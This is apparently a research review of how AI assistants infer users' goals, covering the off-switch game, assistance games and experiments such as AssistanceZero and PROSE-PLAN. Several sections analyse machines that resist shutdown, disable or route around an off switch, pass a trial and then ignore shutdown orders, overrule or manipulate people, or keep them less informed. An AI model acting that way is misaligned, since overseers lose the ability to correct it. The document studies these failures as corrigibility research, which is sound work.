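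How well the method worked depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. Compared with the fixed β, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds where it did little better than guessing. The researchers also helped the judge by checking it against 20 labelled examples for each kind of bias and reversing its verdicts if they were consistently wrong.

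All of these questions have a known right answer, so we can tell which ratings were mistakes. But someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply about their poem hasn't made an error in logic. They may want encouragement, or they may want honest criticism and have enjoyed the praise anyway. To assign a β, the judge would have to decide which of these is the person's goal. The normative assumption would then be inside the judge, where it is harder for the person to see and dispute.

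Horter and colleagues recognize that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic. They respond that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem and other errors of probability. It would be much weaker for flattery or smoking, where psychologists can show that people's choices conflict but not which choice is right.

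The experiment is also limited by its artificial ratings, each of which is either sound or biased. The biased ones all favour an answer that the researchers had identified in advance as biased. Real raters have mixed motives, and a judge might lower β for people who simply have unusual tastes. Testing this would require ratings from real people and an independent measure of what they wanted.

### What developers tell their models to do

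Developers also write down how their models should interpret people's wishes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduced a new version of the company's main public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to look beyond specific instructions and serve people's intentions and values, within limits the company sets. The models should still treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value.

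This is a very different starting point from a feed's. If the smoker asks for a carton, his request outweighs anything the system could infer from his purchases. But "ordinarily" leaves room for other evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Model Spec on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person intends and prefers.

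The document also limits these inferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which someone who earlier mentioned wanting predictable hours asks for help comparing job offers. The model may use this preference if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. A user can also ask for answers from a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't flatter them by adopting one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

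When a person might not endorse their own request on reflection, the model should check with them, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). For the smoker, this could mean asking whether he still wants the carton if he said last week that he was trying to quit. The model wouldn't have to decide which of the two wishes was his goal, but it would have to decide when to ask. An assistant that asked every time would soon become a nuisance, and one that never asked would just be taking orders. (There is also a formal case for deferring to the person, which rests on the machine's uncertainty about what they want.)

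Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explicitly distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Claude should also respect unstated standards, such as the programming language the person is already using, and the person's right to make their own decisions.

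The constitution also says that Claude should give weight to people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It says that technology can easily serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, and that people should return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because the friend adds something to their lives. Under the constitution, it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

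Both companies therefore give special weight to what people would endorse on reflection, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their model. They differ more in how they express this. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Neither company would have the model quietly leave the cigarettes out of the smoker's order, but OpenAI's rules seem to lead more directly to placing the order or checking it with him, while Anthropic's leave more to Claude's judgement about how much to say about his health.

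Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them, as the GPT-4o update showed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new guidelines. The company is looking for training methods that would help models learn the guidelines' principles.

The rules matter more as assistants begin to act without a specific request. Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in September 2025, is an early example. It does research overnight and presents the results in the morning, choosing topics from the person's past conversations and, if they allow it, their email and calendar. A calendar entry for a trip might lead it to suggest restaurants. Without instructions for that day, the system has to infer what would be useful from what the person has been doing. One way to correct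 it is to give each item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

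## Theory of assistants that are uncertain about their user's goals

A rule that tells an assistant to check with its user doesn't specify when checking is worthwhile. One line of theory tries to derive this from the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants. If an assistant is built to do what its user wants but doesn't know what that is, the user's decision carries information the assistant lacks. Leaving the decision to the user can then be the assistant's best option, even if nobody has written a rule telling it to ask.

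### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff, given by the person's reward function. Only the person knows this function. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function the person might have, and revises it after seeing what the person does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, attribute three principles to the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is the person's behaviour.

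The machine in an assistance game learns about the user's goals while it acts, unlike a chatbot trained on a finished reward model. It can therefore put off a decision or ask a question when the answer would improve what it does next.

### The off-switch game

Russell has pointed out that a machine with almost any fixed goal, even fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the machine's uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason.

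In this game, the machine is considering a single action worth U to the person, who knows U. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the machine off.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, and no other move can do better. Compared with the machine's next best option,

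gain from waiting = the smaller of P(U > 0) × average benefit and P(U < 0) × average harm

The first quantity is what the machine would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. If the action could be either good or bad, both quantities are positive, so waiting is strictly better no matter how confident the machine is. This is a version of the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

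The argument for waiting works only because the person's choice depends on U. If the machine might instead be turned off at random, for example by lightning, it would gain nothing by waiting. Its expected result would be an average of the results of acting and being off, which can't exceed the better of the two.

Real people also press the wrong button sometimes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person decides wrongly with probability e in either case. Acting yields 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the machine defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

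value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

With p = 0.6, acting yields 2 and deferring yields 6 − 10e. When p is above one half, deferring beats acting only if e is less than 1 − p.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% |
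| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

When the stakes are equal, whoever is less likely to be wrong should decide. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by asking the person, and does worse on average if the person might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right for a machine not to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

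Asking also takes the person's time. If we subtract 0.5 for that time, the assistant gains nothing by asking at p = 0.95, even when the person never errs.

### Where the error rate comes from

In this calculation, e is the machine's estimate of how often the person errs. If the person errs 2 per cent of the time but the machine estimates 10 per cent, it will go ahead without asking when it is 95 per cent confident.

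A person's error rate is hard to estimate from behaviour, because behaviour is consistent with any goal. A smoker who smokes every day for thirty days has an error rate of 100 per cent if his goal is to quit, and 0 if his goal is to smoke. The case for an assistant deferring to the person therefore depends on a model of human error that can't be obtained from behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the person is noisily rational and allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). This makes deferring to the person look very safe when the stakes are high. With β = 1, the person allows an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.27. They allow an action worth −10 only about once in 22,000 times, for an expected loss of 0.0005. At this value of β, the expected loss from the person's errors never exceeds 0.28, whatever the stakes.

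If the machine's belief about U is also a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (average sensitivity) − |μ| × P(correction)

Sensitivity is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises per unit of U, averaged over the machine's belief. A correction is a decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because corrections are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were.

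The first term can also be negative. If, on average, the person becomes less likely to allow an action as it gets better for them, waiting is never the best move. For example, a smoker who really wants to quit might resist a block on cigarette deliveries more strongly the better it would work.

A machine must represent its uncertainty to make any of these calculations. Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy choices for the machine to learn from. When the machine kept only its best estimate of the function, as a standard neural network would, it never deferred. It sometimes deferred with each of three methods that tracked uncertainty, even when they did so only approximately.

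### Three people with the same error rate

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption of noisy rationality and allows any pattern of human error and any machine belief about U. It shows that the machine's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

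value of deferring = P(good) × P(allowed if good) × benefit − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × harm

Having two error rates shows what a systematic bias does. Suppose the assistant is thinking of ordering the smoker a carton of cigarettes. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to his wanting to smoke, in which case the carton is worth 10 to him. If he really wants to quit, the carton costs him 30. Ordering without asking is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, and asking someone who never errs would be worth 8. Here are three people who each give the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time overall:

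| Person | Refuses a carton that is good for them | Accepts a carton that is bad for them | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 20% | 20% | 5.2 |
| Is too cautious | 25% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Always gives in | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |

Asking the person who always gives in is worth no more than not asking, however many times the assistant asks, because he says yes whichever goal he has. Repeating the question does help with the person who errs at random. If he answers three times, with independent errors, and the assistant follows the majority, the error rate falls to about 10 per cent and the value of asking rises to 6.5.

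The result is worse if the assistant assumes he errs at random. It would then treat his first yes as good evidence that he wants to smoke, and raise the probability of that from 0.8 to 0.94. At 0.94, ordering is worth 7.6 and asking only 7.2, so it would order the next carton without asking. With the right model of his bias, the probability would have stayed at 0.8, because his yes is not evidence of what he wants.

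Benavoli and colleagues criticize Wängberg and colleagues for representing an irrational person as someone who tries to minimize their own utility, which is unrealistic. This doesn't affect the formula, because with only two options any mistake means taking the worse one, whatever the psychology behind it. Their more serious criticism is that the machine in this model never learns the person's preferences. The carton example shows why learning matters, since the assistant there stopped asking after a single answer.

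### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a general objection to Russell's programme, which he called "fully updated deference". He argued that a machine that defers because it is uncertain would do even better to study the person until it is no longer uncertain, and then act on its own judgment. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to accept correction.

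Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, so people could correct that choice, but their objections to the paperclips would have no effect.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, which is that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself whether to act.

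Defenders of the approach reply that a machine which has correctly learned what a person wants doesn't need correcting. This is fair, but it depends entirely on the machine having learned correctly, and many researchers wanted machines to accept correction precisely because they might learn the wrong goal. A machine that has become sure of a wrong goal will treat the person's protests as mistakes. If an assistant is 99 per cent sure that the smoker wants his carton, and assumes he errs 5 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability that he wants to quit only to about 16 per cent.

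The difficulty can arise even when the assistant is unsure of the goal. Suppose it considers the two goals equally likely but has watched the smoker long enough to know that he will accept any carton it offers. If it asks him, he will say yes and get the carton, just as he would have got it without being asked. Deference is useful only if the person's answer depends on their goal in a way that the assistant can't already predict. With Christiano's complete table of behaviour, the assistant could predict every answer, so it would gain nothing by asking the smoker, even though it might still not know what he wants.

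### When the true goal is missing from the prior

The off-switch result also assumes that the machine's prior is correct, so that the true reward function is at least among those it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a single programming error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the assistance game.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows which case holds and can give orders. Nine machines in ten work properly, but the tenth has a sign error in its reward function and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. An order to shut down would let the machine infer which case holds, but both values are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

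The faulty machine meets the −50 case 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so people would be better off not using these machines, whatever orders they gave. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can average 0.9. But that protection fails if the machine can find a route around the place where the order takes effect, because the faulty calculation favours taking it.

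Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably work either. If the reward for being off is large, even machines that work properly shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the machine expects to get by continuing, a trivial side benefit, such as reusing the button's parts, can lead it to remove the button.

The standard defence, associated with Russell, is to use a broad prior. Carey's faulty machine assigns zero probability to the true reward function, so no evidence can raise that probability. If its prior allowed even a small chance that its reward function had the wrong sign, an order to shut down would be evidence that it did. Likewise, a machine whose prior included goals without paperclips could learn from people's objections to paperclips.

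Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues also warn against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies. When they simulated a designer who did this, the machine deferred more but became less useful, because it had too little idea of what people wanted to make good proposals. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Since too little uncertainty is also a problem, because it makes a machine hard to correct, they recommend that designers represent the real uncertainty accurately.

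Carey accepts that the original theorems hold if the prior and the reward function contain no errors, but doubts that anyone can achieve this. Reasoning exactly over every possible world and every possible goal would require far too much computation. Engineers would have to use approximations, any of which could rule out something important.

The prior also has to include a broad range of planners. If it includes only noisily rational people, the machine will still become confident that the daily smoker wants to smoke. A prior that includes every possible bias keeps the machine uncertain, but in the way that makes asking useless.

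One could instead test the machine's model before relying on it. Carey considers a proposal in which the machine obeys every order for a trial period and takes control only if it has predicted those orders accurately. Suppose a flaw in its model of the world makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same. It will predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then carry out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

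### The case for overriding people

In the off-switch game, the machine can bypass the person but not change them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can also change the person, through anything from manipulative advertising to, at the extreme, drugs or brain surgery. They argue that a machine that maximizes an irrational person's reward function will often gain by taking control of that person.

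Suppose the smoker, left alone, gets 6 of the 10 units that his reward function could give him. If a machine turned him into a perfect maximizer of the same function, he would get all 10. Anyone who is less than fully rational would gain in the same way, so by the machine's own standard it should intervene on nearly everyone.

Even a fully rational person might not be safe from having their goals changed by the machine. Suppose the person's life is going as well as it can, which is worth 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. The machine could give them a new goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. Satisfying it is worth 1 if it counts as what they really want, but the machine assigns only a 1 per cent chance to that. If pursuing the new goal lowers the value of the old one only to 0.499, the change has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504. That is more than 0.5, so the machine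 makes the change. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, where a large enough prize makes up for a small probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann also try to define what is wrong with overriding someone's reward function. By their definition, a machine does this when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by that function. This distinguishes an informative advertisement, which helps a shopper get what she already wanted, from a manipulative one, which gets her to buy something she didn't want. But the definition has no neutral baseline. A machine that leaves the smoker as he is also leaves him with regret, so doing nothing counts as overriding his reward function too. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their framework doesn't capture self-determination.

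An obvious fix is to count self-determination among the things people want. If the smoker values running his own life at more than 4 units, turning him into a perfect maximizer would be a net loss. The machine would then have to learn how much he values self-determination, and his behaviour fits many different answers. A designer could instead set the figure by hand, which would be a normative assumption and probably a good one.

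### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

The discussion so far has assumed that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that even when the person is perfectly rational and has the same payoffs as the machine, the machine may still do best by acting without permission.

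In their example, someone wants to delete some files and the machine has a piece of code that might do it. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. These are the payoffs from running it:

| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
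|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person must decide knowing only the system's version. On the old version, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On the new version it is worth +2, so they agree. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The person and the machine do better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code can do little harm and the person still prevents the crash that new code would cause on the old system. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

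Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or letting the machine communicate more can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the person more detailed information made the machine ask less often in the best joint strategy. The better-informed person could make good use of a question about one type of code, so the machine did best by asking only about that type. Letting the machine send one more message can change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

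In these examples the machine skips the question because this helps the person, so willingness to ask is a poor measure of whether a machine is serving its user. When a person doesn't work out what the machine's question implies, giving them more information can make the joint outcome worse, which could give a machine a reason to keep them less informed.

Private information and human error both limit what theorists can guarantee. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a machine in an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed.

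### People who can't rank their options

Benavoli and colleagues argue that people who compare answers for a reward model usually can't reply that neither is better, so someone with conflicting values may look irrational when they aren't.

For example, a carton of cigarettes might score 5 for pleasure and 1 for health, while going without scores 1 for pleasure and 5 for health. A smoker who cares about both has no overall ranking. If he has to choose, he might put slightly more weight on pleasure one day and on health the next, and so order the carton on about half of the days. A machine that assumes a single reward function would treat this variation as random error. Benavoli and colleagues show that the apparent noise grows when the two values favor different options, so a person seems least reliable on the choices that involve a conflict. A machine that treats the conflict as error and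 doesn't represent its own uncertainty will never defer to the person.

Their solution is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the machine learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other move is better by all of the person's values. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring to a rational person was always at least as good as anything else. When the person's values conflict, the theorem often leaves the machine's options unranked.

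Spizzirri argues that incomplete preferences only postpone the problem, because the machine eventually has to order the carton or not. It can apply a hidden weighting of pleasure against health, pick arbitrarily, or ask the person every time, which isn't practical for a system that makes many decisions. Asking would be tiresome for groceries, but it seems right for a large, rare choice, where the person may settle the conflict by deciding.

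Incomplete preferences also describe only some smokers. A person who wavers between two things he values will choose differently on different days, or say that he can't decide. The smoker who gives in on all thirty days shows no such variation. Even if the machine learned that he had two utility functions, it would treat the craving and the wish to quit as equally genuine values, though many people would call one of them a weakness.

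### Putting the off switch first

Another approach, at least for shutdown, is to make obedience a separate priority instead of deriving it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a class of problems where a machine can tamper with its own rewards, maximizing a single reward function can't satisfy all five of the usual criteria for accepting correction. It proposes separate reward functions in a strict order of priority. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose a machine that first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the person's other preferences only to break ties.

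A strict priority on obeying holds however many tasks remain, but enough tasks can outweigh any fixed bonus for obeying. If obeying is worth 100 points and finishing each task is worth 5, a machine with 21 tasks left would score higher by ignoring the order.

Under this rule the machine stops when told to, even if it calculates a 99 per cent chance that stopping is a mistake. It would obey even the toddler in the car. Benavoli and colleagues reply that designers must make stopping safe, just as a qualified pilot is there to take over when someone turns off an aeroplane's autopilot.

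They think strict priority suits shutdown because the instruction is clear. It is much harder to give strict priority to vaguer commands. A machine that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone could never drive to fetch coffee, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. "Do what the smoker really wants" is vaguer still. A working off switch would always let the smoker stop the assistant from ordering his cigarettes or withholding them, but the assistant would still have to choose between the two when he hadn't said anything.

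## Experiments with assistants that are uncertain about their user's goals

An assistant that acts between instructions has to infer what its user wants. Researchers have built several that do this while staying uncertain about the goal. Most researchers tested their assistants on simulated users whose goals they knew, so they could measure exactly how much the assistants helped.

### When inferring the goal beats following orders

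*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a long series of decisions, rather than the single decision in the off-switch game. Each time, a noisily rational person orders a robot to take one of several options, and the robot chooses whether to obey. Each option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and distance, and only the person knows the weights. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and picks the option with the highest estimated reward.

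In the simplest case, the person repeatedly orders one of the same two options, worth 2 and 1, and β = 1. The person orders the better one 73 per cent of the time, so an obedient robot earns 1.73 on average. A robot that has seen enough orders to know which option is better can pick it every time and earn 2. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. Its eventual advantage over an obedient robot is larger when the person is less reliable, but it learns more slowly because that person's orders are noisier evidence.

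The robot can gain only by disobeying orders it takes to be slips. But the person may have a reason that the robot can't see, such as a friend eating at the restaurant that is usually worse. On every such evening, the robot would take the person to the wrong restaurant, a mistake that an obedient robot would avoid.

Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with ten options per decision. Robots that were missing some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could earn less than an obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still earned more than an obedient one. Suppose, for example, that a café sells a small weak coffee, a medium one and a large strong one. A robot that considers only size and strength, and gives each a fixed weight per unit, will always rate the small or the large coffee at least as highly as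 the medium. If the person orders the medium because it is the only fair-trade one, which the robot doesn't consider, the robot will keep overruling them.

As with inferences from a single choice, a wrong β can be harmless. A robot that uses the weights that make the orders most likely picks the same option as it would with the right β. The theoretically best robot also uses prior beliefs about the weights, so a wrong β can change its choice.

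The researchers also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders, then checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. With the right features, it would have followed nearly all of them. If it would have refused many of them, it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this reduced the losses from missing features and added none when the features were right. But the test can detect only orders that the robot's features can't explain. The smoker's daily order for cigarettes would pass easily, because a liking for cigarettes explains it.

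### When the person is still learning

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated people who are still learning what they like, unlike the people in the obedience simulations, who already know. Each of four options gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and otherwise gives nothing. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to play, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees the person's suggestions but not the rewards.

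The researchers trained robots to help five kinds of learner, and another robot to help someone who already knows the best option and makes only random errors. This is how much each robot changed the learner's total reward, compared with playing alone:

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option that has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
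| Repeats an option after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumes the person already knows what they like has no reason to try anything other than what they choose. If someone has one bad meal at a new restaurant and goes back to the familiar one, the robot will keep taking them there, and neither will find out that the new place is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that always chooses the person's most frequent suggestion can get stuck on a worse option forever if the person is still learning and always suggests whatever has worked best so far.

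The learner who switches after every loss did badly alone but was the easiest to help. The robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last round produced a reward, which gives it all the information it needs to play well. With help, this learner earned 3.5 units less than it would have by always playing the best option, close to the 3.2-unit loss of the best unassisted learner. Across a range of learners, those whose early suggestions carried more information about the best option did better with help (the correlation between information and loss was −0.82).

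Using the wrong model of learning was risky too. The robot trained for the almost optimal learner reduced the reward of four of the five kinds of learner. But the robot trained for the learner in the first row helped all four less skilled learners, so an assistant may not need to know exactly how its user learns.

In another version, the robot must either play an option itself or let the person play. The trained robot first tried all the options so that the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally played what it thought was the best option. This suggests that the right time to ask about someone's tastes is after they have had some experience. The evidence is only suggestive because the people were simulated and followed simple textbook strategies.

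### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. Earlier assistance-game experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10^400 possible houses.

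The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several simulated builders with them. The table gives the percentage of the house that each completed when working alone:

| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| Imitates the recorded people | 9 | 41 | 71 |
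| Combines imitation with planning | 26 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | 25 | 80 | 95 |

The noisily rational builder was far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The imitator predicted them well, but its small errors accumulated. The combination worked best overall, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. They could fit these models because they knew what each person was trying to build, as was also the case with the learned planners tested on grids.

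A standard reinforcement learning method failed at the assistant's task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does in chess, and favours those with the highest expected score. With a simulated partner that imitated people, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, while the standard method built at most 7 per cent.

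Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI. The first predicted the person's next action, like autocomplete, and took it when confident. The second was the first with further training to imitate a human expert helper. The simulated person placed or broke 245 blocks alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

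The comparison favours AssistanceZero somewhat, because the recordings of the expert helper came from only about nine sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise for as long as the researchers liked. The researchers also didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply here because people would have to judge single actions, such as whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

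After a practice round, real people then built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0.

Participants were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. It had learned, without a programmed rule, to treat a person's correction as evidence about the goal, as an assistant should under the theory of assistance games.

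The assistant also helped when its model of the person was somewhat wrong. The researchers trained assistants with eight different simulated builders and tested each assistant with the others. In most cases, the assistant still reduced the builder's work, and at least as much of the house was finished. But all of the builders, real and simulated, were trying to follow the blueprint, so a window in the wrong place was by definition a mistake. A closer match to the smoker would be someone who plans a small house every morning and adds another tower every afternoon, with no blueprint to show which they really want.

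### Suggestions that are too hard to check

An assistant can also leave the decision to the user by making a proposal for them to accept or reject. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) point out that people may reject a good proposal because it is too hard to evaluate. For example, a programmer might turn down a large rewrite that would improve the code, but accept a small patch that is easy to check.

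In their model, the user accepts a proposal with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(gain − ρd²)))

where gain is how much better the proposed change would make things for the user, and d is how big the change is. The number ρ is how costly the user finds it to check a change, and κ, like β, is how reliably they choose. A rejection is therefore ambiguous, because the gain may have been too small or the checking too hard.

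Suppose the user's goal is six steps away and worth 9.5, with ρ = 0.3 and κ = 1. If the assistant proposes going straight there, the checking penalty is 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, and the user accepts only 21 per cent of the time. If it first proposes a point halfway, worth 3.5, the user accepts 69 per cent of the time, and then accepts the remaining three steps 96 per cent of the time. If the assistant proposes each half once, the user accepts both 67 per cent of the time.

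This is one of the tasks that Zhu and colleagues simulated. The assistant can make five proposals, and at first it doesn't know which of four branches leads to the user's goal or how costly the user finds checking. Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, considers how the user might respond to each proposal, what it would learn from the response and what it would propose next. The table gives the percentage of 200 simulated users who reached their goal:

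| Assistant | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Ignores the cost of checking | 0 |
| Assumes a typical cost and looks one proposal ahead | 20.0 |
| Infers this user's cost and looks one proposal ahead | 21.5 |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5 |
| Looks two proposals ahead but doesn't plan to learn from responses | 76.5 |
| Knows the user's goal and cost | 99.0 |

The fifth assistant learns from responses but doesn't consider what it could learn when it chooses a proposal. It beat the full method by 25 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals already produce informative responses in this task, so planning for them is partly redundant. That would explain why the full method did no better, but not why it did so much worse.

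They designed a second task in which the assistant must give up some immediate value to learn the user's goal. PROSE-PLAN succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for the simpler two-step planner. Planning to learn can therefore help or hurt depending on the task. When checking was easier in the first task, PROSE-PLAN also lost its advantage over the assistants that look one proposal ahead.

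Their analysis of the formula gives a reason not to judge an assistant by how often users accept its proposals. To learn how burdensome a user finds checking, an assistant should propose something the user will probably reject. Users accept most small changes and reject most huge ones whatever their ρ, so these responses reveal little about it. In the researchers' example, where the gain equals the distance d, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2. The most informative distance is about 3, where the user accepts only 18 per cent of the time.

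All the users were simulated, and they followed the same formula that PROSE-PLAN used to interpret them. Real users may reject a proposal for reasons unrelated to its size, such as annoyance at repeated suggestions.

### When a correction goes unheard

Even a perfectly rational user can be unable to correct an assistant that is uncertain about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) with an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two block shapes. Each has one block left to place, and the person goes first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

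Suppose the person wants shape A, but the robot starts with a probability of only 20 per cent for A. The person places a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, since either order works for B. The robot's probability for A therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have become certain of B. The person therefore can't get shape A whatever they do. This holds whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

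The robot fails because it assumes the person acts as if working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what they communicate. This robot models a person working with the ordinary, slightly noisy robot. If that person wanted B, they would do better to place the first block on top, because this makes the ordinary robot certain of B. The new robot therefore infers A from a block at the side. With a perfectly rational person, it becomes certain of the goal after one move and completes the right shape, whatever its initial belief.

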